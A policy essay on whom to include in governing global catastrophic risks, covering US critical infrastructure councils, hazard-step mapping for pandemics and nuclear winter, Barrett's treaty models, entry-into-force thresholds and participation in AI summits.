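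| List | Groups | Chemicals | Food | Space | Research | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US critical infrastructure | 16 | Yes | Yes | No | Mainly health and defence | Yes, under finance |
| EU resilience directive | 11 | No | Yes | Yes | Medicines only | No |
| EU cybersecurity directive | 18 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| UN major groups | 9 | Under business | Farmers have their own group | Under business | Scientists have their own group | Under business |

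The choice of sectors depends heavily on a list's purpose. The EU includes chemical makers on its cybersecurity list but not on its resilience list, although the companies and countries are the same.

### The end of CIPAC and what replaced it

Companies will not describe their weaknesses to a government if competitors and attackers can read the minutes. American law normally requires groups that advise the federal government to meet in public and keep open records. From 2006, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) allowed the sector councils to advise the government without following these rules. According to DHS's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2024), successive secretaries had exempted CIPAC from the law since it began, and the department renewed the council for another two years in September 2024.

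DHS abolished the council six months later, in March 2025, as part of a wider cut in federal advisory bodies. The sector partnerships continued, but they lost the legal basis for confidential talks. According to Smart Cities Dive, industry representatives said their sectors had stopped discussing some sensitive matters with the government.

CIPAC's replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), came in July 2026. It allows four types of council: for a single sector, for problems that cross sectors, for industries that span several sectors, and for regions. It runs for two years at a time, and DHS can renew it indefinitely. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* quotes the official notice as exempting ANCHOR-CI from the open-meetings law and presents this as a key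 difference from CIPAC, but CIPAC had the same exemption.

ANCHOR-CI lacks the liability protections that companies had under CIPAC, Smart Cities Dive reports, and the security chief of a health-sector warning centre said that companies had relied on those protections to speak candidly. A separate law shields companies that share information about cyber threats, but that protection was due to expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress acted, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Banks and utilities were asking for an extension to 2035.

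Industry largely organised and governed its own councils under CIPAC, but CISA now approves the councils, their leaders and their members, and can appoint others. Kelly Rae Murray, a former CISA official, warns in HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* that the councils could lose their independence and candour as a result. Murray now runs a cross-sector industry body, so she might be expected to prefer industry-led councils, but her concern is reasonable. For catastrophic risk, the change also has an advantage, because CISA can appoint a newcomer whose products endanger everyone else, whereas industry councils have little reason to invite one. Neither system gives a seat to people who would suffer from a disaster but own no infrastructure.

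### How far other governments involve companies

The American disruption came as consultation was weakening in other countries too. The OECD's 2026 report *Tracking Progress in the Governance of Critical Risks* uses surveys from 2022 to 2025 to examine how governments have applied a recommendation that the organisation adopted in 2014. Every government that had adopted the recommendation had some mechanism for consulting stakeholders. But fewer lead agencies than in 2016 consulted a variety of stakeholders when making policy, and fewer than half of responding governments shared information with infrastructure owners and operators about the risk of malicious attacks.

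This is a poor result, because the operators would have to stop an attack or repair the damage. A lack of legal powers does not seem to be the main cause. The OECD's *Ensuring the resilience of critical infrastructure* found that 19 of 27 countries had laws or policies on sharing information about infrastructure risks. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because they come from different groups of countries and the second covers all types of risk, but they suggest that many governments have channels they don't fully use. Governments also answered the survey themselves, and companies might have described the relationship less favourably.

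The OECD is revising the recommendation and has opened a consultation on the draft to businesses, civil society and interested citizens (OECD, 2026). In its progress report, the OECD suggests that the new version give more guidance on supply chains and emerging risks, both of which matter for the gaps described below.

### The 2022 Act and RAND's six hazards

The United States is unusual in having a law specifically about global catastrophic risk. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 defines this as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back civilisation on a global scale, with no minimum death toll. It requires the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment within a year and then every ten years. Each assessment must estimate the total risk over the next 30 years, analyse the most worrying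 threats, list even very unlikely ones, and forecast whether the risk will rise or fall over the next decade.

The Act requires DHS and FEMA to work with the federal offices listed in 16 entries in the U.S. Code. These include the Treasury, NASA, the Geological Survey and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but not the Department of Agriculture. The Act lists no industry at this stage, though DHS and FEMA may add "other stakeholders" as they see fit. *Senate Report 117-254* describes an earlier version of the bill that would have created a standing interagency committee. The version that passed gives DHS no new authority except to coordinate the work.

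RAND, an American research organisation, carried out the assessment for DHS and FEMA and published it in October 2024, ten months after the deadline. It covered severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, rapid and severe climate change, and AI. RAND based this list on the Act, which gives the first five as examples and adds threats from "emerging technologies". It took AI as its emerging technology and dealt with engineered pathogens under pandemics. This was a sensible way to answer Congress, but it meant that the Act largely determined which specialists and industries were relevant. Severe solar storms, for instance, are not among the six, so electricity companies appear as victims of other hazards and not as the main people to consult about solar storms.

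The Act also requires DHS to add to federal emergency plans an annex explaining how the government would meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe. Once the annex is written, FEMA has a year to test it in an exercise, and a report to Congress is due within a year of the exercise. But the Act sets no deadline for the annex itself, so neither of the later deadlines starts to run until DHS writes it.

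The planners must assume that a catastrophe has knocked out infrastructure on a large scale. The U.S. Code lists five sectors that may be affected: transport, communications, energy, health care and water. The list omits food, even though nuclear war, an asteroid impact and a supervolcano could all kill mainly through famine. The planners must also assume that state and local governments are badly damaged or barely functioning. Federal policy has since moved toward relying more on those governments. A presidential order of March 2025 calls on states and localities to take more responsibility for preparedness, and DHS justifies the regional councils in ANCHOR-CI on the same grounds. This approach may work well for hurricanes, but the Act requires planners to prepare for catastrophes in which state and local governments can't be counted on.

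### Mapping a hazard step by step

A designer can avoid such omissions by starting from the hazard and turning to the official list only afterwards. The procedure has six parts.

1. Write the hazard out as a chain of steps, from the activity that makes it possible, through the harm, to recovery.
2. For each step, name the organisations that could stop it, slow it or, if it is useful, keep it going.
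3. Where a step depends on a particular input, add the supplier as a step of its own.
4. Match the organisations to the official list. Count a step as covered only if the description of a sector plainly includes them.
5. For each match, note whether the list deals with the sector's role in this hazard or only with keeping the sector in operation.
6. For each missed step, invite the organisations concerned, find another body that already deals with them, or record why they can stay out.

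The third part identifies dependencies that are easy to overlook. In January 2019, on the coldest day of the year, a fire broke out at a small gas pumping station in rural Michigan. The governor had to ask residents to turn down their heating to keep the state's gas system from collapsing, and carmakers had to shut their plants temporarily. An inventory of large or famous assets would probably have left out that station.

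Designers do not need a completely new map for each hazard, because hazards that involve different people at the start can unfold in much the same way later. *Adapt Research Ltd Maps Global Catastrophic Risk Gaps in 152 Papers* (2026) describes a review that grouped hazards by how they cause harm, and explains that a nuclear winter and a very large eruption both end in failed harvests, while a cyberattack and a severe solar storm can both end in a blackout.

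### A severe engineered pandemic

The table shows the steps in the civilian route to an engineered pandemic and compares them with the American list. A state weapons programme could carry out the first four steps itself, and no list of economic sectors would cover such a programme.

| Step | Who controls it | US sector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay for work on dangerous pathogens | Research agencies, foundations | None |
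| 2. Design the pathogen | Developers of AI models and biological software | Information technology |
| 3. Supply the DNA | DNA synthesis firms | None |
| 4. Build and test the pathogen | Laboratories | Health care |
| 5. Carry infected people between countries | Airlines, airports, shipping lines | Transport |
| 6. Detect the outbreak | Clinics, public health laboratories | Health care |
| 7. Make vaccines, drugs and masks | Manufacturers | Health care |
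| 8. Supply the ingredients | Chemical and drug makers abroad | None |
| 9. Treat the sick | Hospitals, ambulance services | Health care, emergency services |
| 10. Keep food, water and power flowing | Farms, shops, utilities | Food, water, energy |

The list covers seven of the ten steps. It includes two of the four steps before the pathogen is loose and five of the six after.

It is doubtful whether software developers and medical laboratories should count as coverage. They are on the list because the country depends on their products and research, not because a user might design a pathogen or one might leak from a freezer. Without them, the list covers only five of the ten steps, all after the release. Other laws restrain some of the people involved, such as the federal controls on who may hold the most dangerous pathogens, so a step missing from the list may still be regulated. But someone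 who chose a meeting's participants from the list alone would invite people who could help cope with a pandemic and hardly anyone who could prevent one.

### A sudden loss of sunlight

Here the cause is a nuclear war, followed by several years of nuclear winter. If the cause were a volcano, the first step would disappear and the rest would stay the same.

| Step | Who controls it | US sector |
|---|---|---|
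| 1. Build and maintain the weapons | Defence contractors | Defence industry |
| 2. Measure the smoke and forecast growing seasons | Weather agencies, operators of observation satellites | None |
| 3. Supply imported fertiliser and seed | Producers abroad | None |
| 4. Grow what will still grow | Farms | Food and agriculture |
| 5. Make food without sunlight | Paper mills, firms that grow protein from gas | None |
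| 6. Keep selling grain across borders | Exporters abroad | None |
| 7. Move the food | Ports, railways, shipping lines | Transport |
| 8. Store, process and distribute it | Grain stores, food companies, shops | Food and agriculture |
| 9. Pay for imports and cover farm losses | Banks, insurers | Finance |
| 10. Provide heat, power and clean water | Utilities | Energy, water |

The list covers six steps and misses four. The fifth step is the least familiar. Researchers who study food in disasters have proposed converting paper mills to make sugar from wood fibre, and making protein with bacteria that feed on natural gas. The companies that own this equipment are not in the food business, so people planning around the food sector would not think to invite them.

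The first step again counts as covered only on a generous reading, because the Department of Defense looks after the weapons industry to keep it producing. Without that step, the list covers five steps, as it does for the pandemic, and again all of them come after the disaster has begun. Both European lists include space, which would bring in some of the satellite operators in the second step.

The five sectors that the 2022 Act names control only two of the ten steps, transport and utilities, compared with five steps and part of a sixth in the pandemic. A plan limited to these sectors could keep electricity and trains running while there is very little food to transport. Under the Act, the affected sectors "may include" these five, so DHS can add food when it writes the annex, and it should.

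Splitting hospital care into intensive care, nursing and ambulances would raise the pandemic score without bringing in anyone new. The totals also can't be used to judge which hazard has better governance, because the steps are not equally important. The exercise is useful mainly for finding missed steps. For each one, the designer can invite someone specific or write down a reason for leaving the step out.

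### Industries that lists tend to miss

New industries are often missing because the categories predate them. AI is not one of the 16 American sectors. Johnson describes an August 2026 proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit group, to designate AI models, data centres and chips as a sector under CISA. The group argued that an attack on a few widely used models could spread to many industries at once. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, expected at least the most advanced models to count as critical one day, whether in a new sector or an existing one. But he also predicted that agencies would fight over which of them would lead, and noted that the space and cloud computing industries had made similar claims. Murray says logistics companies and data centres also lack an obvious sector. ANCHOR-CI's industry councils could give such industries a place faster than a new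 presidential directive could, if CISA approves the councils.

Foreign suppliers are missing because a national agency has no authority over them. Three of the seven missed steps in the two maps involve foreign producers. The OECD says that COVID-19 exposed the fragility of global supply chains for essential goods, and that international cooperation remains among the least developed and least practised parts of crisis management. Governments have started to map their supply chains, so they at least know whose cooperation they need. An international framework can do more because the suppliers' own governments may be members.

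The American list includes financiers and insurers, while the EU lists include banks but not insurers. The lists include these sectors because the economy needs loans and payments to continue. But financiers and insurers can also influence a hazard at its source, by refusing to fund a dangerous project or by charging more to insure a careless laboratory, and compulsory insurance would strengthen that influence. A designer who wants them for this purpose should invite the people who decide what to fund and insure, because the staff who attend infrastructure meetings are usually those who keep payment systems running.

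The most serious gap concerns industries that create hazards, and adding more sectors won't close it. Designation mainly brings protection and support. If the United States designated AI, the companies would get government help against hackers, which could reduce the risk of theft or sabotage, but the designation wouldn't limit what they build. The chemical industry was an exception for a time. CISA ran a programme that required high-risk chemical plants to guard against terrorists who might exploit them, treating the plants as a danger as well as an asset. Congress let the programme lapse in July 2023, although the House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it. CISA has since offered the plants voluntary help. A framework meant to restrain an industry therefore needs explicit powers to do so, because listing the industry doesn't provide them.

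### The case for a short list

American experience with lists of individual assets is a strong reason not to invite everyone on the map. The Department of Homeland Security's national database held 160 key assets in 2003 and 77,069 in 2006, by which time it included petting zoos and water parks alongside nuclear power plants. The department's inspector general found many entries whose importance was not apparent, and no assurance that the database contained the assets that mattered.

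A short list is useful only if someone has decided what it is for. Congress ordered a shorter, classified list in 2007, and by May 2021 it held 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the top category. But CISA and others told government auditors in 2022 that the results were of little use, and some states had stopped contributing because of the cost and the expertise required.

Long lists of sectors also have drawbacks. Agencies use designation to decide where to put limited staff and money, so each added sector leaves less for the others. Murray points out that firms with sites across the country, or with products that many sectors use, cannot sit on every council they might join. The largest companies can, so a framework with many councils may get most of its industry input from them. And because designation brings free services and access to officials, industries have a reason to lobby for it whether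 or not they matter to the hazard.

Regulators often use size thresholds to limit how many firms a rule covers. The EU's cybersecurity directive mostly exempts small firms, and the draft American rule on reporting cyberattacks also has a size test. Such thresholds make sense when the aim is to keep services running, since the failure of a small supplier usually disrupts little. They are a bad way to decide which hazard producers to cover, because one small DNA synthesis firm that sells to anybody could undo the precautions that all the large ones take.

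CISA's 55 "national critical functions" offer another way to stay selective. They list things that must continue, such as supplying water, without fixing in advance which industry is responsible. A framework can be similarly flexible by keeping a small permanent membership and using a map to add members for each hazard. For a loss of sunlight, the permanent members might come from food, transport, finance, energy and water. The additions would be forecasters, foreign suppliers of fertiliser and seed, grain exporters, and companies that could make food without the sun. These nine groups are seven fewer than the American list of sectors, and they cover every step on the map except building the weapons, which belongs in a framework with the power to limit them.

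## Choosing which governments must take part

Grain exporters and weapons builders answer to their own governments, so an international framework usually applies to them only if those governments join. Few frameworks include all 193 UN members, and one that requires every member to join may never take effect. Only some governments are indispensable, and which ones depends on how the efforts of different states combine to make everyone safer.

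### Three ways of producing safety

In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer described a low-lying island on which each resident owns a slice of land and builds the sea wall at its edge. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch of wall, so the laziest resident sets the protection for everybody. Economists had usually assumed that contributions to a shared good add up. Hirshleifer pointed out that sometimes only the smallest contribution counts, as on the island, and sometimes only the largest. Scott Barrett, another economist, applied these distinctions to global problems in his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*

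Asteroid deflection depends on the single best effort. If one space agency pushes an asteroid off course, the whole world is safe from it, and a second attempt helps only if the first fails. NASA showed in 2022 that it could shift a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. The indispensable governments are therefore the few with capable space agencies, which is why the mission planning group admits only those able to contribute to a space mission. Rhodes and Kemp see little problem with this at present, because the UN committee on outer space, which had 92 members when they wrote, is open to every UN member and sends its recommendations to the General Assembly for approval. They are more concerned about continuity if a major partner withdrew. Partly for that reason, the group has a permanent secretariat in the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, but the secretariat could not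 replace a partner's ability to launch spacecraft.

A government isn't entitled to decide alone just because the work can't be done without it. An asteroid deflection that only partly succeeds moves the predicted point of impact along a line across the Earth's surface, and could move it from one country to another. Governments along that line have good reason to demand a say before anyone launches, even if they have no rockets.

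Limiting greenhouse gases depends on countries' combined efforts. According to the European Commission, six emitters (China, the United States, India, the European Union, Russia and Brazil) produced about 63% of global greenhouse gas emissions in 2023. A climate treaty can't succeed without most of these six, but leaving out any one small emitter would make almost no difference.

Disease eradication depends on the weakest national effort, because a virus that survives in one country can spread to all the others. Every government is therefore indispensable, and the ones least able to do the work matter most. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in 1977 in Somalia, a poor country with few doctors, and in 2025 wild polio was endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Governments that lack the means to do the work need money and staff from elsewhere, and inviting them to take part is of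 little use without that help.

Preventing a man-made catastrophe also often depends on the weakest effort, but only among the states that could cause one. A single nuclear-armed government could start a nuclear war, however restrained the other eight were. More governments must take part in governing DNA synthesis, because a customer turned away in one country can order from a firm in another.

Many hazards involve more than one of these patterns. In a pandemic, vaccine design depends mostly on the best laboratory, the supply of doses on total production, and the safe storage of dangerous pathogens on the most careless laboratory. So it makes more sense to sort each step of a hazard than the hazard as a whole. A designer who has already mapped the steps to choose sectors can use the same map to choose governments.

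### Treaties that nobody can enforce

Problems whose outcome depends on the sum of everyone's efforts are especially prone to free riders, actors that enjoy the safety others provide without contributing to it. No outside authority can make a state join a treaty or stay in it. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) built two models of treaties under that condition, and the treaties achieved very little in both.

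In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2013) describes a treaty as self-enforcing if no member wants to leave, no outsider wants to join, the members don't want to rewrite their obligations, and the outsiders don't want to behave differently. The linear version, which Barrett (1998) uses in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, is the easiest to work through.

Suppose N identical states can each act or do nothing. Acting costs a state c and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of b. Assume b is smaller than c, so no state gains by acting alone, and c is smaller than Nb, so the world gains whenever a state acts. States first decide whether to join a treaty. The members then do whatever gives them the highest combined payoff, while each outsider does whatever gives it the highest payoff.

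1. An outsider never acts, because it would pay c to receive b.
2. With k members, each member's action costs c and brings the members kb between them. They act only if kb is at least c, so k has to be at least c/b.
3. Suppose k is the smallest whole number that meets this condition. If one member leaves, the rest no longer find it worthwhile to act, and the leaver loses the benefit of the entire treaty. Nobody leaves.
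4. Suppose k is any larger. One member can now leave and the others will carry on. The leaver saves c and gives up only b, so members keep leaving until the treaty has shrunk to the size in step 3.

Suppose there are 100 states, and each state that acts bears a cost of 10 and gives every state a benefit of 3. Then c/b is 3.33 and the stable treaty has four members. Each member receives 12 and pays 10, for a net gain of 2. The 96 outsiders gain 12 each, which brings the world's total gain to 1,160. If all 100 states acted, each would gain 290 and the world would gain 29,000, so the treaty achieves 4% of the possible gain.

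The treaty secures a share of the gains from full cooperation equal to its membership divided by N, which is roughly the cost of an action divided by its benefit to the whole world. Treaties therefore secure a smaller share when there is more to gain. If the benefit in the example drops from 3 to 0.15, the stable treaty has 67 members, but full cooperation is then worth only 5 to each state instead of 290. Barrett concludes that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, and that "small" can mean fewer than three or as many as 200, depending on the problem.

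These results depend on assumptions that designers may be able to change. One is that states are identical, unlike real ones. Allowing for differences doesn't seem to help by itself. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018) modelled two types of country that differ in how much pollution harms them, and the stable coalitions were still very small. Another assumption is that states decide only once. If they decide repeatedly and care enough about the future, a large treaty can survive because each member expects that its own departure would end the treaty. Barrett doubts that such threats are believable, since after one state leaves, the others usually do better by continuing to cooperate than by abandoning the treaty to punish it. One of his two 1994 models repeats the game forever but rules out punishments that the members would later want to renegotiate, and it gives the same discouraging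 result.

Changing the costs of joining or staying out works better. A treaty can have more members and remain stable if they invest in a technology that becomes cheaper as more states use it, or if staying out is expensive, as it was under the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade with non-members.

The Paris Agreement's near-universal membership doesn't refute the model, which predicts how many states will do more than they would have done anyway. Each party to the agreement sets its own target, and a treaty that requires little of its members can have any number of them. The number of signatures is therefore not evidence of safety.

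### What a known danger line changes

Free riding is less tempting when everyone knows exactly where disaster begins. Barrett explains why with an experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues. Six players received €40 each and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, each had a 90% chance of losing that money. Each player ends up with €20 if everyone gives €20, but with only €4 on average if nobody gives anything. Yet only half of the ten groups reached the target, mainly, Barrett thinks, because the players weren't allowed to communicate.

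A treaty would solve this problem, because its members can make a player who stays out contribute more than it would by signing. If five players sign and the sixth refuses, the five can contribute €84 in total, which is €36 less than is needed to prevent the disaster. The sixth then loses nothing by contributing the €36, since it would keep €4, the same amount it could expect if it let the disaster happen. It would have kept €20 by signing. The five members keep €23.20 each. In the linear model, by contrast, a state that leaves a large treaty contributes nothing and the others go on protecting it.

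Governments seldom know the threshold for avoiding a catastrophe. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how much this matters. They put players in groups of ten and gave each player enough money to contribute ten chips that cost €0.10 each and ten that cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each player. If the group contributed fewer than 150 of its 200 chips, every player lost €15. Before choosing, the players could propose a group target and make non-binding pledges. In one variation, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. In another, the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20. A third variation combined both uncertainties.

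When the players know that the threshold is 150, the incentives favour cooperation. If everyone is giving 15 chips, a player who gives none saves €6 but loses €15.75. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, the group does best by contributing everything. But a player who then keeps the ten expensive chips saves €10 and loses only about €2 on average, from €0.50 in lost benefits plus a 10% chance of losing €15.

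The players behaved much as these calculations suggest. Groups that knew the threshold generally avoided the loss, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) varied how uncertain the threshold was and found that cooperation survived a small amount of uncertainty but not a large amount. Still, groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups facing only gradual harm with no threshold, according to a review of such experiments in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

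The experiments are useful for working out who is indispensable, although players with equal means and a few euros at stake are a weak guide to how governments behave. In a group of ten with 200 chips and a threshold of 150, any three players who refuse to contribute make disaster certain, because the other seven have only 140 chips. The group can still reach the threshold if only two refuse. A designer can do the same calculation for real states, which are much less equal. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* describes the case in which the world can't avoid a threshold unless China and the United States cut their emissions. Each then has its own reason to act, provided it is confident that enough others will.

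Most global catastrophes have no threshold this clear. Nobody knows how many burning cities would cause a nuclear winter, and estimates of climate tipping points span wide ranges. Barrett concludes that an approaching catastrophe with an uncertain threshold makes cooperation more necessary but no more likely. Better science would help a treaty only if it greatly narrowed the range and avoiding the catastrophe was worth much more than it cost.

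### How many must join before a treaty takes effect

A participation threshold sets the number or kind of states that must join before a treaty binds anyone. In principle, it can stop free riding. If the 100 states in the earlier example agree that their treaty will take effect only when all of them have joined, each must choose between a gain of 290 and nothing. But if one state refuses, the other 99 can drop the condition and still gain 287 each, while the holdout gains 297. A government that expects the others to drop the condition has no reason to join.

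Treaties on catastrophic risks have used very different thresholds.

| Treaty | Who must join | Opened | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The US, the UK, the Soviet Union and 40 others | 1968 | 1970 |
| Montreal Protocol | 11 states with two-thirds of consumption | 1987 | 1989 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 states | 1993 | 1997 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 named states | 1996 | No |
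| Paris Agreement | 55 parties with 55% of emissions | 2016 | 2016 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Any 50 states | 2017 | 2021 |

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows the danger of requiring named states to ratify, because any one of them can keep the treaty from entering into force. Its negotiators wanted the ban to include everyone who might build a bomb, so they listed 44 countries that had taken part in the talks and had nuclear power or research reactors. Nearly 180 states have ratified the treaty, but nine of the 44 are not among them. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying, India, North Korea and Pakistan haven't signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

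The negotiators had a good reason for wanting all 44 states to take part, since one state's tests can lead others to test. But that reason didn't justify giving each of them a veto. A ban in force among 35 of them would still have been worthwhile, and it would have allowed on-site inspections, which can't begin until the treaty takes effect. Parts of the arrangement work even though the treaty isn't in force. A worldwide network of sensors monitors for explosions, and from 1999 to 2025 North Korea was the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon.

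The Chemical Weapons Convention carried the opposite risk because ratification by any 65 states was enough to bring it into force. When Hungary became the 65th in October 1996, neither the United States nor Russia had ratified, although the two held more than 90% of the chemical weapons that governments have since declared. If both had stayed out, the convention would have covered very little. But the approaching start date put pressure on them to join. The US Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect in April 1997, after supporters warned that the United States would otherwise have no seat on its governing council and no inspectors. Russia ratified in November.

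To take effect, the Paris Agreement needed a minimum number of parties that together produced a minimum share of emissions, so neither many small emitters nor a few large ones could have brought it into force alone. It took effect less than seven months after opening for signature, helped by China and the United States joining together in September 2016. Its predecessor, the Kyoto Protocol, also required 55 states and 55% of emissions, but counted only the emissions of industrialised countries. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the protocol couldn't take effect without Russia, which accounted for about 17% of those emissions and didn't ratify until late 2004. A threshold based on shares can therefore create a veto, just as a list of required countries does, and treaty designers should check in advance who would hold it.

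A threshold also matters only when an agreement first takes effect. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, but the agreement stayed in force throughout.

The treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons needed only 50 states to take effect, which made the treaty possible. More than 70 have now joined, none of them nuclear-armed. Supporters hope it will make the weapons harder to defend politically, as earlier bans did for landmines. That may happen over time, but for now the treaty does not bind the nine governments that have nuclear weapons.

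The best general rule seems to be to set the threshold as a share of the dangerous activity, low enough that no single government can block the treaty. Naming a state makes sense only if the treaty would be pointless without that state. The Non-Proliferation Treaty named three nuclear powers, all of which ratified it, and France and China joined in 1992 without having been named. A clause letting the states that have ratified waive the threshold after, say, five years would also have given the test ban's supporters an alternative to waiting.

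### Who takes part in governing AI

No treaty on artificial intelligence has worldwide membership, so participation depends mostly on invitations. In 2024, the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI counted which countries belonged to seven international initiatives: the OECD's and the G20's principles, statements by the G7 and the Global Partnership on AI, the declarations of the first two AI summits, and the drafting of a Council of Europe convention. It found that only the G7 members were party to all seven, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were party to none.

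The count somewhat overstates the exclusion, because countries can't apply to join the G7 and the advisory body left out regional agreements. But it probably also overstates how much some of the included countries took part, since a government can sign a declaration without helping to write it.

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The British government invited 27 countries and the European Union, including China, Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil, and all 28 signed the summit's declaration. On the second day, a smaller group of leaders agreed on a further statement about safety testing. The Seoul summit in 2024 had the same 28 participants and another smaller meeting of leaders. The hosts of the third summit, in Paris in 2025, expected more than 90 countries.

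*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), written shortly before the Paris meeting, compares four ways of choosing participants. The host can decide, which is quick but may change the membership every year and look like favouritism. A fixed group can admit countries by agreed criteria, such as AI capability, which brings continuity but allows a few powerful states to dominate. The host can invite guests to join a permanent core of countries, though this creates some tension between the two groups. The summit can also be open to every country, which gives it the broadest legitimacy but makes decisions hardest to reach.

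One recommendation is to combine two tracks. The first would cover the governance of the most capable AI systems, and its members would set its agenda and choose future hosts. The second would bring together a much wider set of countries to discuss how AI can serve the public. Membership of the first track would depend on factors such as a country's AI capability, its jurisdiction over leading developers, its concentration of expert talent, and whether it has or is developing regulations. Leading AI companies would also join the first track, possibly as observers.

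The proposal has the great advantage of keeping China and the United States in the same small group. Velasco and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on the existing network of AI safety institutes, because China doesn't belong to it and might feel shut out. Their criteria for membership are less convincing. The 16 possible members they list for the first track are the European Union, five of its member states (France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands), the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Australia and the United Arab Emirates. None is in Africa or Latin America. It is hard to see which criterion admits Spain but not Israel or Brazil. Almost any government could claim to be developing regulations, while requiring jurisdiction over leading developers would produce a much shorter list. A designer who adopts criteria like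 these should publish how each applicant scored.

The split between the tracks also limits the discussion of dangers to a few states, leaving most of the world to discuss only benefits. A catastrophe caused by an advanced AI system could also harm people in countries without AI companies, so their governments need at least some access to the track on dangers.

### The New Delhi summit

India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026, the first in the Global South (Nolan, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). It came closer to universal participation than the earlier three. Delegations came from more than 100 countries and 20 international organisations, according to NeGD's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, an Indian government page. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) puts the figure at about 118 countries. A foreign ministry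 spokesman, quoted in New Kerala's *India AI Summit 2026 Hailed as Grand Success, Showcases Global Leadership* (2026), said 20 world leaders and 45 ministerial-level delegations attended.

Reports differ on how many countries and international organisations signed the declaration, mainly because signatures kept arriving. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 88 signatories on 21 February and 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. LatestLY's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes With Landmark Global Declarations* (2026) gives 92 by 2 March. One published version of the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) lists 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

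The list includes the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom. Including the United States and the United Kingdom was an achievement, because both had refused to sign the Paris declaration a year earlier. The list also includes Bhutan, Fiji, Gambia and Suriname, none of which belonged to any of the UN's seven initiatives.

However, the declaration commits its signatories to almost nothing. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses the word "risk". Its paragraph on security recognises the importance of secure AI systems and of voluntary measures by industry, but doesn't ask any government to do anything specific. The summit also offered a slightly more specific charter on wider access to AI resources, but only 22 countries supported it, even though it was also voluntary.

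This sequence of summits is only weak evidence for Barrett's argument that membership grows as obligations shrink. The Bletchley Declaration wasn't binding either, and each host has chosen topics to suit its own priorities. India wanted a summit about access and development, and might have produced a similar text with only 28 participants. Including more countries didn't by itself give those previously excluded a say in decisions about dangerous systems, because those decisions had largely dropped off the agenda by the time they arrived.

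Switzerland will hold the next summit in Geneva in June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists participants from governments, international organisations, universities, companies and civil society, but gives no criteria for choosing among governments. Swiss President Guy Parmelin has urged smaller nations to organise so that a few major powers don't control AI governance, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*.

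### Small clubs and universal membership

Other groups are competing for the same governments. Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025, brings together countries that supply chips, computing power and critical minerals. In June 2026, Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026) reported wide interest in this American effort. A smaller group of ten countries, including India and the United States, signed a declaration in November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). In July, China announced a rival cooperation body aimed at the Global South, and the UN held its first dialogue on AI governance. Emrys Schoemaker argues in The Global's *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026) that poorer states are left to choose between patrons, and that joining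 a bloc lends it legitimacy but gives them little influence over its rules.

The case for small clubs is strong when a few states account for most of the problem. Those states can bargain in detail, notice when one of them cheats, and begin without waiting for everyone else. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* recommends negotiating on climate with only the twenty or so largest emitters, and finds that emissions would fall even if the talks split into two or three competing treaties. Choosing members by the size of their emissions matters, because the column finds no benefit in dividing the UN's members into smaller groups such as the European Union.

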